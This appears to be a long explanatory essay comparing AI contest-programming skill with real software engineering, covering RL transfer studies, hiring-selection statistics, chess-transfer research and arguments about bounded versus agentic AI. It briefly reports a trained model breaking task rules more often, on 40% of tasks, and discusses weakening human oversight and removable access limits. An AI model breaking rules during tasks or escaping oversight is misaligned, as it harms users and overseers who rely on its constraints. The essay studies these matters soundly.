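Chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 tries. However, the count of 77 may come from a different run than the scores, because the researchers list 12 newly solved tasks among the 40 held-out office tasks but report only 11 passes there for the trained model. A test using only the two SWE-Bench Pro scores gives z ≈ 2.6, or about a 1 in 100 chance, which is still fairly good evidence that this trained model is better than the original.

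The result is much weaker evidence about office training in general. Surge AI trained one model once, and another run on the same tasks might gain more or less. It also didn't test the two stages separately. Kimi K2.6 had probably learned a great deal about software, so Qwen may have picked up habits such as frequent testing by imitating it. A second and third pass through the tasks during RL made the model worse, which suggests that a model soon learns all it can from 363 tasks.

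Office-work training was also not compared with an equal amount of training on contest problems or repository issues, so it may have been a less efficient way to improve SWE-Bench Pro scores than either.

### What coding tasks taught

In October 2026 the group published a study of training on software itself. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-written tasks, 1,000 involving changes to repositories and 700 involving command-line work. They used only RL, without a stronger model for Kimi to imitate.

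The reward was the share of the requested checks that an attempt passed, but it fell to zero if the attempt broke any existing behaviour covered by a test. An attempt that passed three of 12 new checks scored 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but failed one of 100 old tests scored zero. The model therefore could not make up for breaking existing behaviour by completing more of the new feature.

Partial credit matters most on hard tasks. If each attempt has a 10% chance of complete success, all eight attempts in a group fail about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Those groups would provide no training signal under a pass-or-fail reward, but partial credit can still reward the attempts that came closest.

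| Benchmark | Before | After | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | 0.089 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if training had no effect. Three of the six p-values are above the usual 0.05 threshold, but the combined p-value is below 0.001, even after counting the closely related third and fourth versions of Terminal-Bench only once.

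Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new facts about software. Their main evidence is that the original model usually came close to solving DeepSWE tasks. On one task in FastAPI, a Python framework for web services, it built almost everything in a list of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place. It passed 121 of 137 tests and failed the other 16 because those functions were not where the request had specified. The trained model passed all 137.

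In other cases the trained model found a better way to check its work. A SWE-Marathon task required a program to decompress files but supplied no tool for making compressed test files. The model first wrote a compressor, then checked that its decompressor recovered the original files. Even with such habits, the median DeepSWE attempt fell from 150 steps to 98.

This explanation is plausible for tasks the model had nearly completed. But the researchers again chose their examples from new successes. Most of the benchmarks also resembled the training tasks, so some of the gain may come from practice at that kind of work.

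A third Surge AI study suggests that the habits are less general than the October results imply. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained a separate version of an Nvidia model on each of five kinds of task. The version trained on software improved by 5.2 points on SWE-bench Pro V2 but scored half a point lower on SWE-bench Verified in the same harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it gained 6.3 points in a harness used for training but only 1.6 in another, which could be chance. If the model had learned a general way of finishing work, it should have improved in all of these settings.

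Another version practised answering questions about PDF documents. It gained 8.0 points on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks done in business software, though it had never trained with such tools. But the share of tasks on which it broke at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. A version trained to act inside simulated companies gained more and broke rules less often, on 32.5% of tasks instead of 37.3%. Its training had penalised unwanted changes, whereas a model answering questions about a PDF has nothing to damage. Training may therefore make a model better at completing tasks without teaching it to avoid harm along the way.

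### From repositories to other reasoning

In early 2025, Meta tested transfer in the other direction. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on bug fixes from the history of public repositories. For each fix, the model read the issue and the relevant files and wrote a patch. The reward was the textual similarity between its patch and the developer's, from 0 to 1, or −1 if the patch had the wrong format. Computing this reward required no slow test runs, but it undervalued correct fixes that looked different from the developer's.

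The researchers also trained a comparison model with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples from the same bug fixes, mixed with general coding and conversation data. They then tested both models on other kinds of work.

| Test | Original | After RL | After imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing short functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2% | 79.9% | 73.2% |
| Using software libraries (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 28.4% | 28.4% | 25.7% |
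| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 61.9% | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| Mathematics, strict answer format (MATH) | 63.2% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| Mathematics, lenient answer format (MATH) | 70.9% | 73.7% | 71.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.5% | 86.8% | 85.3% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that RL on repository work improved general reasoning and that imitation lowered performance on average. In mathematics, RL raised the strict score by 10.5 points but the lenient score by only 2.8, so nearly three quarters of the strict gain came from giving answers in the required format. The average loss from imitation also depends on the marking. With the study's five categories weighted equally, the imitation model lost about 1.3 points under strict marking and gained about 0.7 under lenient marking.

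The large gain in predicting a program's output is more convincing evidence of transfer. But imitation produced almost the same gain, so the improvement probably came from practice in reasoning about code and did not depend on RL.

In a partial replication, *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on about 13,000 attempts at repository issues. Scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 58.0% to 66.2% for the smaller model and from 60.4% to 72.6% for the larger, while MMLU scores barely changed. This matches Meta's finding that reasoning improves more than factual knowledge.

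This evidence is still inconclusive. The Qwen models were trained to imitate successful attempts by GLM-4.7, a stronger model, and may have learned its general style of reasoning. They were also base models, without the usual training in following instructions, so almost any well-organised examples might have helped them give usable answers. Meta's direct follow-up, *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), reports gains from having a model create and repair its own bugs, but these gains were on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, which are both repository tests.

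Skill with code does not automatically carry over to office work either. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) concludes from business simulations that coding agents still fail to generalise to complex workflows.

### What contests leave out

Long office tasks and long repository tasks both start with material that other people made. The agent has to find the parts that matter and change some of them while leaving the rest intact, and an early mistake can spoil all the later work. It also has to decide which evidence to trust. In the CLIXML task, an existing test was out of date, whereas a contestant whose program fails a test should nearly always change the program.

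A contest problem fits on a page, and the contestant starts with an empty file. Contests give plenty of practice in dividing a problem into parts and checking an answer, as o3 did when it compared fast programs with slow ones. They give much less practice in gathering scattered information or in making dozens of changes while still meeting earlier requirements.

*Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that searching for information matters. In three kinds of repository work, exploring the code took up the largest share of agents' actions. A model trained on simpler exercises, such as finding a function from its description, gained 25.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, although none of the exercises involved resolving an issue. Training on writing a standalone script in an otherwise empty repository did not transfer well. That exercise was the closest in the study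 to a contest problem, but the scripts were far easier than contest problems, and the models learned by imitation.

Realism seems to matter less than these demands. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with RL in one simulated setting at a time and found that its success in the others usually fell. Its success rate on laboratory tasks fell from 18.0% to 10.0% after training on household chores, but only to 13.0% after training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. The least harmful settings combined long plans with a lot of information to read at each step. Adding irrelevant text to the settings usually made the declines smaller, which is evidence that the amount of information matters, but the researchers did not vary the length of the plans.

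Surge AI's office tasks were also a closed domain. If the gain on SWE-Bench Pro is real, skills learned in a closed domain can transfer outside it, and contest training may transfer poorly because of what contestants practise rather than because contests have exact rules. The experiment proposed earlier for contest training would test this if it included another group of copies that practised office tasks.

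## Whether human contest winners make better engineers

Employers wondered how well contest skill carries over to engineering long before AI systems entered contests. The most widely repeated answer comes from Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. In a 2015 lecture, Norvig said that Google had applied machine learning to its hiring and found that winning programming contests was a negative factor for job performance. He suggested that contest winners were used to producing solutions fast, while people did better at Google if they worked slowly and made sure things were right.

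Norvig made the remark while answering questions, more than an hour into the lecture. It spread that April after a blogger posted the clip in *being good at programming competitions* (2015). The blogger agreed with Norvig and advised employers not to hire competitive programmers. Norvig has since withdrawn the claim, and critics have found other problems with it.

### What Google measured

The claim that programming competitions produce bad engineers goes back to a model that a Google team built in the mid-2000s, according to Bartholomew Furrow's *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*. Furrow used to lead engineering for Code Jam, Google's programming contest. The model scored how well each feature of an employee predicted job performance, and contest participation got a negative score. But the feature recorded only whether someone had taken part, so the winner of a major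 international contest got the same label as someone who had lost a weak regional round of the ICPC. If Furrow is right, the result doesn't show how winners in particular performed.

Such a model can give contests a negative score even if contestants did better than their colleagues. Suppose contestants usually interview well, and the model adds 20 points for a good interview and subtracts 10 for contests. A contestant who interviewed well still scores 10 points higher than a colleague with neither. Furrow found similarly odd scores in a model that predicted clicks on advertisements, where a feature could look harmful only because another feature already accounted for its benefit.

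Furrow also recalls hearing that senior engineers heavily criticised the study and that Google soon ended the project, but calls this hearsay. Neither Furrow nor Norvig gives the number of employees studied or the size of the effect.

### How hiring can create a negative correlation

Everyone in Google's data had passed its hiring process, and critics pointed out that this alone could produce a negative correlation. Suppose each applicant has a contest score and a job score, which are unrelated and each spread evenly from 0 to 100. A company that hires everyone whose scores add up to at least 150 will hire one applicant in eight.

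| Contest score | Job scores among those hired | Average job score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 100 only | 100 |
| 60 | 90 to 100 | 95 |
| 80 | 70 to 100 | 85 |
| 100 | 50 to 100 | 75 |

A weak contestant is hired only if they are excellent at the job, while a contest champion can be hired with a mediocre job score. Among those hired, the average job score falls by half a point for every extra contest point. The two scores have the same spread in this group, so their correlation equals the slope, −0.5, compared with zero among all applicants.

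Contestants in this example are no worse at the job than anyone else, but the company makes a mistake by rewarding a score that is unrelated to the work. Its employees average 83 on the job score. If it could hire the same number of people on job scores alone, they would average 94.

Contest skill can correlate with better job performance among applicants but worse performance among employees. In *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job*, Erik Bernhardsson simulated applicants whose contest and job scores had a slight positive correlation. When the simulated company hired perfectly, the correlation among employees was almost 0.2. It turned negative when the company gave contests too much weight, and positive again when the company reduced that weight. Bernhardsson added that real employers see only noisy signs of ability, so they should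 give some weight to anything that correlates with good work. In a later post, *How to hire smarter than the market* (2020), he concluded that Google had probably given contests too much weight.

Furrow's own career fits this. Google hired Furrow, who had no experience, as an intern after one phone interview, on the strength of a physics degree and a good Code Jam result.

Promotion can have the same effect. A model in *On the Negative Correlation Between Performance and Experience and Education* assumes that experience and education make every worker more productive. Companies promote workers who become productive enough, so the experienced people still in a job tend to be those who gained least from their experience. Within that job, experience can then be correlated with lower productivity.

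### Norvig's correction

Norvig gave a different reason for dropping the claim. In a comment on the discussion site Hacker News, he wrote that the correlation had been real in a small initial data set but went away when Google gathered more data. An archived copy of the comment from about 2022 has no username, but there is little doubt that Norvig wrote it. The writer apologises for causing the confusion, one participant points out that the comment is Norvig's, and another recalls hearing the claim from him in person in 2011.

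Norvig concluded that anyone who studies many rare events will find some false correlations and can easily invent stories to explain them. Suppose a company has ten contest winners. Even if winning makes no difference, chance will typically put their average performance about a third of a standard deviation above or below everyone else's. If the company checks 100 equally rare features that also make no difference, about five will be off by more than 0.6 standard deviations. Norvig's story about fast, careless contest winners may have been an explanation for a correlation that arose by chance.

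The selection effect doesn't go away with more data. In the hiring example, a sample of 50 employees might give a correlation from −0.3 to −0.7, and a sample of 50,000 would give almost exactly −0.5. So if the correlation at Google vanished in a larger sample of similar employees, selection was not the main cause of the early result. Selection could explain both results only if Google had changed how it hired between the two samples.

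The corrected result still needs careful interpretation, because hiring can hide a correlation that exists among applicants. If scores follow bell curves and a company hires the top eighth of applicants by the sum of their contest and job scores, a correlation of about 0.7 among applicants shrinks to zero among employees. This is an extreme case, since no real company can observe job scores before hiring. Still, Norvig's correction only removes the evidence that contest success is a bad sign. It doesn't show that contest success is useless for predicting job performance.

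### Coding challenges and personality

Researchers have done little controlled work on what contest skill indicates about a programmer. For *A theory on individual characteristics of successful coding challenge solvers* (2019), Wyrich, Graziotin and Wagner gave 32 software engineering students at the University of Stuttgart three short algorithmic problems. They scored each program on correctness and on how its running time grew with input size.

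The easiest problem was much like the smallest-difference problem described at the start. Students had to count the pairs of numbers in a list that differed by a given amount. Twenty-eight solved it, but 26 of them compared every number with every other.

Students with more years of programming did better (a correlation of 0.42), as did those with better grades in their data structures course (0.56, among the 18 who had a grade). More conscientious students did worse (−0.35). This last result comes closest to supporting Norvig's story, since employers usually want conscientious people, who are thorough and finish what they start. With only 32 students, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.62 to almost zero. The researchers also calculated 29 correlations and found five significant, when one or two would be expected by chance.

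The study did not measure anyone's performance at work. Its closest measure was students' public code. The eight who had contributed at least one pull request averaged 1.16 points out of 4, compared with 0.98 for the rest, and the number of pull requests had no visible relationship with the score. Few of the students had practised for contests. Twenty-one had attempted no coding challenges in the past year, including the only one who got full marks.

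In *From Code to Career*, Akib, Muhammed and colleagues (2025) linked the Codeforces records of 625 competitive programmers to their job status and found that higher-rated users tended to have better jobs. Their best model sorted users into four levels, from "needs further practice" to "ready for top tech companies", with 88.8% accuracy. Always guessing the most common level would have been 53% accurate.

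Many technology companies use contest-like problems in interviews, so contest practice could help people get hired even if it didn't improve their work afterwards.

### Interviews as predictors

Psychologists measure how well a hiring method works by its validity, the correlation between people's results on it and their later job performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares its validity estimates, which cover many occupations, with an influential set from 1998.

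| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work itself | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A structured interview asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers the same way. A coding interview could belong in several of these rows because it is partly a sample of the work, partly a test of knowledge, partly a test of general ability, and often an unstructured conversation as well. Based on these figures, its validity for software jobs could be anywhere in a wide range.

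The revised estimates are lower mainly because earlier researchers had corrected too much for the selection effect. When a company hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores vary less and predict job performance less well, so researchers scale the correlation up. But about 80% of the studies tested employees whom companies had hired in other ways, where the distortion is usually small. Selection may have hidden a useful correlation in Google's data, because Google hired partly on contest results, but this defence of contests won't work for a company that ignores those results when hiring.

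There is little direct evidence on technical interviews. Brown and Vaishampayan (2025) conclude in *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines* that technology companies mostly hire by intuition. They cite the case of Max Howell, who wrote Homebrew, a tool that most of Google's engineers used. Google rejected him after he failed to invert a binary tree, a standard algorithm exercise, on a whiteboard.

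In *Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?*, an experiment from NC State and Microsoft, Mahnaz Behroozi and colleagues randomly assigned 48 computer science students to solve a problem on a whiteboard either alone or in front of an interviewer. Those who were watched performed less than half as well as those who worked alone. A technical interview may therefore reject people who could solve the same problem at their desks.

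The content of the questions may be less of a problem. Romaniuk (2026), in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, checked 945 practice questions and found that most tested knowledge with a plausible use in an ordinary software project. That doesn't show that good answers predict good work. Romaniuk also surveyed 911 people about how interviews had changed since 2005. Within each period, each respondent gave the same answer to all four questions about relevance, so the results on relevance deserve little weight.

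### Chess lessons and school mathematics

None of these studies trained programmers on contest problems and then followed their work. Psychologists have done something similar with chess by teaching it to children and testing them on other subjects.

Chess players score higher than non-players on tests related to intelligence. *Checking the "Academic Selection" argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) combined seven studies with 485 participants and found a gap of 0.49 standard deviations, which puts the average player ahead of about 69% of non-players. But this may be because able people are more likely to take up chess and stay with it.

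Experiments with chess lessons looked promising at first. The main evidence is *Beyond the 64 Squares*, a meta-analysis of 24 studies and 5,221 children. Sala and Gobet (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that it found average gains of 0.38 standard deviations in mathematics, 0.25 in literacy and 0.34 overall. *Your move*, a study of chess and mathematics scores, cites the meta-analysis as evidence that chess skills transfer.

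Sala and Gobet themselves disagree with that reading, because nearly all the studies compared chess with ordinary lessons. Children may try harder because they are doing something new with an enthusiastic teacher. An active control group, which does a different new activity, accounts for this. The only chess study with such a group found a gain of 0.10. Studies of music lessons show the same pattern with far more data, with a gain of 0.25 against ordinary lessons and 0.03 against another activity.

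*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017) reports two experiments in Italian schools. In the larger, 53 children had 25 hours of chess, 82 had 25 hours of checkers and 98 had only their usual lessons. After adjustment for age and earlier scores, the chess group averaged 1.64 out of 6 on a mathematics test, the checkers group 1.75 and the usual-lessons group 1.83, differences small enough to be due to chance. In the smaller experiment, with 52 children, one class played chess and another played Go in place of some mathematics and science lessons. The chess class did no better than a class that kept its usual lessons, but with only one class in each group, differences between teachers could have affected the scores more than the games did.

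In a much larger English trial, schools gave 1,965 pupils 25 to 30 hours of chess over a year, while 1,900 others had ordinary lessons. A year after the chess lessons ended, the two groups did equally well in public exams in mathematics, science and literacy. Exams that late could have missed a short-lived benefit, but there was no sign of a lasting one. Gobet and Sala's later review, *Cognitive Training*, still found too few chess studies with active controls to give a firm estimate.

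Sala and Gobet explain these results with an old theory that skills transfer between two activities to the extent that the activities share elements. Strong chess players recognise tens of thousands of patterns of pieces, which are no use in algebra. Contest programming shares much more with software engineering, including languages, debugging and many of the algorithms, so the theory predicts more transfer from contests than from chess, mostly to the parts of engineering that resemble a contest. The theory also fits the office-work results fairly well.

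### From people to models

An employer can learn more from a person's contest result than from a model's. General ability helps people with both contests and engineering, so a medal can be a good sign even if the training for it taught nothing useful at work. The medallist has also lived among other people, and will probably understand what users want without being told, such as that an alarm set for seven should ring at seven local time after its owner flies to Lisbon.

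A language model picks up much of this everyday knowledge from pretraining, but its developers can then improve its contest skill without improving the rest as much. A model such as o1-mini can therefore do well in contests without doing well at repository work. Human winners also succeed with a handful of attempts, while Nvidia's IOI system relied on writing a large number of programs.

The statistical warnings apply to models too. If companies release only models that are strong at something, contest and repository scores could be negatively correlated among released models even if contest training is harmless. Comparing only five or six models can also easily mislead, as Google's small data set did.

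Evidence about how people learn is harder to apply to AI. The schoolchildren had about 25 hours of chess, while a model can practise on thousands of problems and make many attempts at each. A neural network may also store what it learns quite differently from a chess player. Training experiments on copies of one model are much better evidence about AI than studies of people, because researchers can train the copies differently but can't give the same programmer two careers, one with contests and one without.

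## How far the comparison with board games holds, and what it says about confining AI capability

Chess programs have been stronger than every human player for about two decades, and a chess engine still can't do anything except play chess. If skill at programming contests were as narrow, people could build systems that were superhuman at contests but neither useful nor dangerous anywhere else. Some writers on AI safety argue more generally that society can get the benefits of very capable AI from systems that each do a bounded job. The contest results support that argument to the extent that the systems that win contests resemble chess engines.

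### What game programs could and could not do

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a search method called minimax. The program lists its possible moves, the replies to each move, the replies to those, and so on. It gives each position at the end of these lines a score, positive if White is better off, then works backwards on the assumption that White always picks the highest score and Black the lowest. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can reach a position worth +3 or one worth −5, and after the second, +1 or 0. Black would choose −5 and 0, so White should play the second move, even though the first could lead to the best position. Deep Blue looked 17 or 18 moves ahead on average, counting each player's moves separately, according to Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*

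Programs like this score chess positions using rules that people write, such as one point for a pawn and nine for a queen, with extra points for well-placed pieces. Minimax works for many other two-player games, but somebody has to write new scoring rules for each one.

DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of a game and learned to score positions by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates who will win from a position and which moves are worth considering, and a search uses those estimates to choose a move. Training adjusted the network to predict the results of the self-play games and the moves that the search had ranked highly. As the estimates improved, the search chose better moves, which produced better games to learn from.

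*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and beat Stockfish, the leading program, which examined 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong, because one design mastered chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). Only the learning method was general, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and the chess network could not play Go.

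Diplomacy is harder to learn this way because it requires negotiation. Seven players control European powers, make private agreements that they are free to break, and then reveal their moves at the same time. In chess, a strategy that a perfect opponent cannot beat is safe against everybody. But a Diplomacy player needs allies, and a program that has negotiated only with copies of itself may develop habits that people won't go along with.

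Meta therefore trained Cicero, which it announced in 2022, on about 40,000 online games that included the players' messages. A planning program predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

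Cicero's language model learned English from ordinary internet text before it was trained on Diplomacy. Although the game has fixed rules, Cicero needed this outside knowledge to talk with other players. Its skill was still narrow because its planner worked only on the Diplomacy map, so it couldn't have negotiated the price of a house.

### Micro-worlds and everyday knowledge

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus explained why success in artificial settings might not extend to ordinary life. Around 1970, AI researchers built programs for "micro-worlds", such as a table of coloured blocks that Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could discuss and rearrange. They hoped to enlarge and combine these settings until they covered the everyday world. Dreyfus (1981) argued in *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* that this would not work. He reasoned that the designers of a micro-world leave out the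 background knowledge people use to make sense of ordinary situations, so it is not a small piece of the everyday world, and combining many micro-worlds does not restore that knowledge.

In a lecture, Dreyfus (1998) described a micro-world as an area where solutions do not depend on common sense. He illustrated how hard common sense is to write down with the rule that someone who already has one of a thing won't want another as a present. The rule is false for marbles, cookies and dollar bills, and even these exceptions have exceptions, since a child can have too many marbles. The calendar issue is difficult for a similar reason, because no short rule covers every kind of event.

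Language models have avoided this problem by learning in the opposite order, absorbing a great deal of common sense from ordinary text before they practise in closed domains. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* described an early stage of this change. After twenty years without a solution to the common-sense problem, Winograd had abandoned AI, and other researchers had turned from written rules to neural networks. Dreyfus's argument therefore applies to Deep Blue and AlphaZero, which learned only about games, but much less to a model that already has broad knowledge when it starts practising for contests.

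Ensmenger's history of computer chess is a warning about how contests may affect AI research. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly used in genetics experiments. Claude Shannon had chosen chess in 1950 partly because its moves and goal were sharply defined. Chess also had a notation, many recorded games and regular tournaments. Shannon preferred programs that would consider only promising moves, as people do, but he described the simpler minimax search in detail. Minimax was easy to program and played better on faster computers. After a minimax program won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost abandoned the alternatives. Ensmenger concludes that computer chess distracted them from more general methods and produced few fundamental insights.

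Programming contests offer researchers the same conveniences as board games, including thousands of old problems with tests. But AI companies have not neglected other work to the same extent. DeepSeek trained R1 on bug fixes as well as contest problems, and Anthropic deliberately put less emphasis on contests. Developers can also apply the same reinforcement learning to contests, repositories and office work, whereas chess scoring rules are useful only in chess.

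Ensmenger also distinguishes the parts of software that are general mathematics, such as sorting algorithms, from the parts that depend on a company's culture, an industry's informal standards or a government's rules. Contests test the mathematical parts almost exclusively.

### Five kinds of task compared

The five properties of a closed domain show where the comparison with chess holds.

| Task | Complete statement | Fixed goal | Cheap and decisive checking | No lasting side effects | World that does not change in response |
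| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes, when the game ends | Yes | The opponent responds, but only within the rules |
| Exact contests | Yes, apart from occasional mistakes | Yes | Yes, though tests can miss errors | Yes | Yes, and interactive judges follow fixed rules |
| Heuristic contests | Yes | Yes | A quick score, but nobody knows the best possible one | Yes | Yes |
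| Repository benchmarks | Usually, but some requests omit details that the tests require | Yes | Quick, but some tests reject correct patches or accept wrong ones | Yes, because the work happens in a container | Yes |
| Deployed software | Rarely | No, people change their minds | Tests cover part of it and people judge the rest | No | No, users and other programs adapt |

On these measures, an exact contest is very close to chess. A heuristic contest may be even closer, because chess programs also look for good moves without being able to prove that those moves are the best. So the comparison holds well for the tasks themselves.

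The largest difference in the table is between repository benchmarks and deployed software. These benchmarks use real code but have most of the properties of a contest.

Diplomacy does not fit neatly into any row. The rules define every move and decide who wins, but players can send any message and react to messages in ways that no rule describes. A domain can therefore have a closed goal and some open actions.

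### A closed task does not mean a confined solver

The table describes tasks, but the safety argument also depends on a claim about the systems that perform them. A solver is confined to a task if it can do little else. Deep Blue was a confined solver working on a closed task, and people can easily assume that closed tasks and confined solvers always go together.

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, but the AI systems that tackled programming contests in 2025 and 2026 and are described here did not learn programming that way. GPT-5 solved nearly all the problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, and OpenAI offered the same model to the public for writing, research and general advice. GrandCode and Nvidia's IOI system were contest specialists, but their developers had built them from general models.

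Contest systems also differ from chess engines in what they produce. A chess move has no effect outside the game, but code can do anything that the computer running it allows. The judging system normally runs the code in a sealed environment with no network connection, so during the contest it can do no more harm than a chess move. But this protection comes from the judges' computer. The same model could write a program that deletes files or searches a network for weak passwords, and somebody could run it elsewhere.

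A chess engine is therefore confined by its lack of other skills, while a contest system is confined mainly by its lack of access. Limits on access can work well, but a company can remove them in an afternoon by connecting the model to its email and servers, whereas the same connections would not enable Deep Blue to write an email.

### The case for bounded AI

We can set out the safety argument as three premises and a conclusion:

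1. An AI system can be superhuman at a task while having little ability or inclination to act outside it.
2. People can get most of what they want from AI by dividing the work into tasks of this kind.
3. A system with little ability or inclination to act outside its task will not pursue outcomes in the wider world.
4. So people can get most of what they want from superhuman AI without building systems that pursue such outcomes.

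Chess is good evidence that some tasks satisfy the first premise. The second premise is a much stronger claim. Even if developers can divide a large program into fully specified parts, as Lehman thought, somebody has to choose and revise the parts. If an AI system also does that work, it is no longer working on a closed task.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes a book-length case for bounded systems, which Drexler calls services. A translation system, for example, receives a text, produces another text and stops. It might translate better if it knew a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but if developers optimised it for quality and efficiency, it would use this knowledge only for translating. Drexler therefore accepts that a safe system may know a great deal about the world, as long as its task is bounded.

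Drexler also expected optimisation to remove abilities that a task doesn't need, just as a car built for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. An efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route, because abilities that don't help with translation use resources. This argument depends on developers penalising a system for abilities it doesn't use.

The leading contest systems do not fit this prediction well. Developers found it easier to start from a general model than to build a narrow one, probably because many uses can share the cost of training. A general model that costs as much to train as ten specialists is still cheaper for a company that needs twenty services. Keeping unused knowledge can also require little computation. Nvidia's IOI model uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token, though the rest still take up memory.

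Smaller contest models are closer to what Drexler described. Nemotron-Cascade 2 did much better at contests than a Qwen model of similar size, but much worse at resolving repository issues. Drexler also suggested that developers could transfer skills from a broadly trained system to a more compact one. Nvidia did something similar when it trained a small model on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1-0528. The small model outperformed the larger one only on contest problems, but it still resolved 43% of the repository issues, so it was far from confined to contests.

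In a later post, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that the 2019 report's general account of how people develop and organise AI still fits well, even though language models had turned out very differently from what the report anticipated. This is a reasonable defence of part of the argument, because a company can give a general model one bounded job at a time, with limited information and no memory of earlier jobs. But the safety then depends on people continuing to use the model this way.

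The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similarly reassuring conclusion, but their argument doesn't depend on AI skills being narrow. They distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world, and expect people and organisations to keep control of advanced AI. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they reject the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous, and expect a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

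In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan also distinguishes new AI methods from the products companies build with them and from people's gradual adoption of those products. Tests of a model don't measure whether a product is useful. For example, a model may do well on the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. The evidence on software supports this. Maintainers rejected many patches that had passed their tests, and large increases in coding activity led to much smaller increases in releases.

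However, slow adoption doesn't guarantee lasting human control. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. At the company that He and colleagues studied, control weakened during gradual adoption. The company still decided what to build, but less than a year after it set its target, people were reviewing a smaller share of the code.

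### Why developers turn tools into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that we should expect this. The essay responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who compared safe AI with Google Maps. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would work out the best action and then carry it out.

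Gwern's first argument is economic. When AI speeds up one part of a job, the human part takes up a larger share of the total time, so employers have more to gain by removing it. Suppose a patch takes four hours to write and one hour to review. Dropping the review would shorten the job from five hours to four, saving a fifth of the time. If AI cuts the writing to six minutes, dropping the review would shorten the job from 66 minutes to six, making it 11 times as fast.

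Chess has already gone through this change in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later the human players mainly chose between moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

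The chess comparison fits contest programming well, since a person could probably add little to the best systems, but it fits deployed software less well. A chess player's advice has no value once the program finds better moves, because both have the same goal and the rules decide who wins. A calendar user, however, has information the model lacks about what the user wants. Companies may still remove people from the process too early, but for a long time they would lose useful information by doing so.

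Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which information to collect, which calculations to run and how long to think. It can also choose to do nothing, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a system that cannot act.

Results from coding systems support this argument. GrandCode and OpenAI's o3 both ran code to check their ideas, and o3-mini solved far more repository tasks with OpenAI's internal tools than with a harness that led it through fixed steps. The two setups may have differed in other ways, but o3-mini's ability to choose its own actions probably explains much of the gap.

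But these systems acted in restricted settings. o3 needed to run code, but not to send emails or spend money. An agent can be active within a restricted setting, just as AlphaZero's search constantly chose which moves to examine without affecting anything except a game. Gwern's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that developers will keep building passive tools, but a weaker reason to expect every capable system to get access to the wider world. That expectation depends more on the economic argument.

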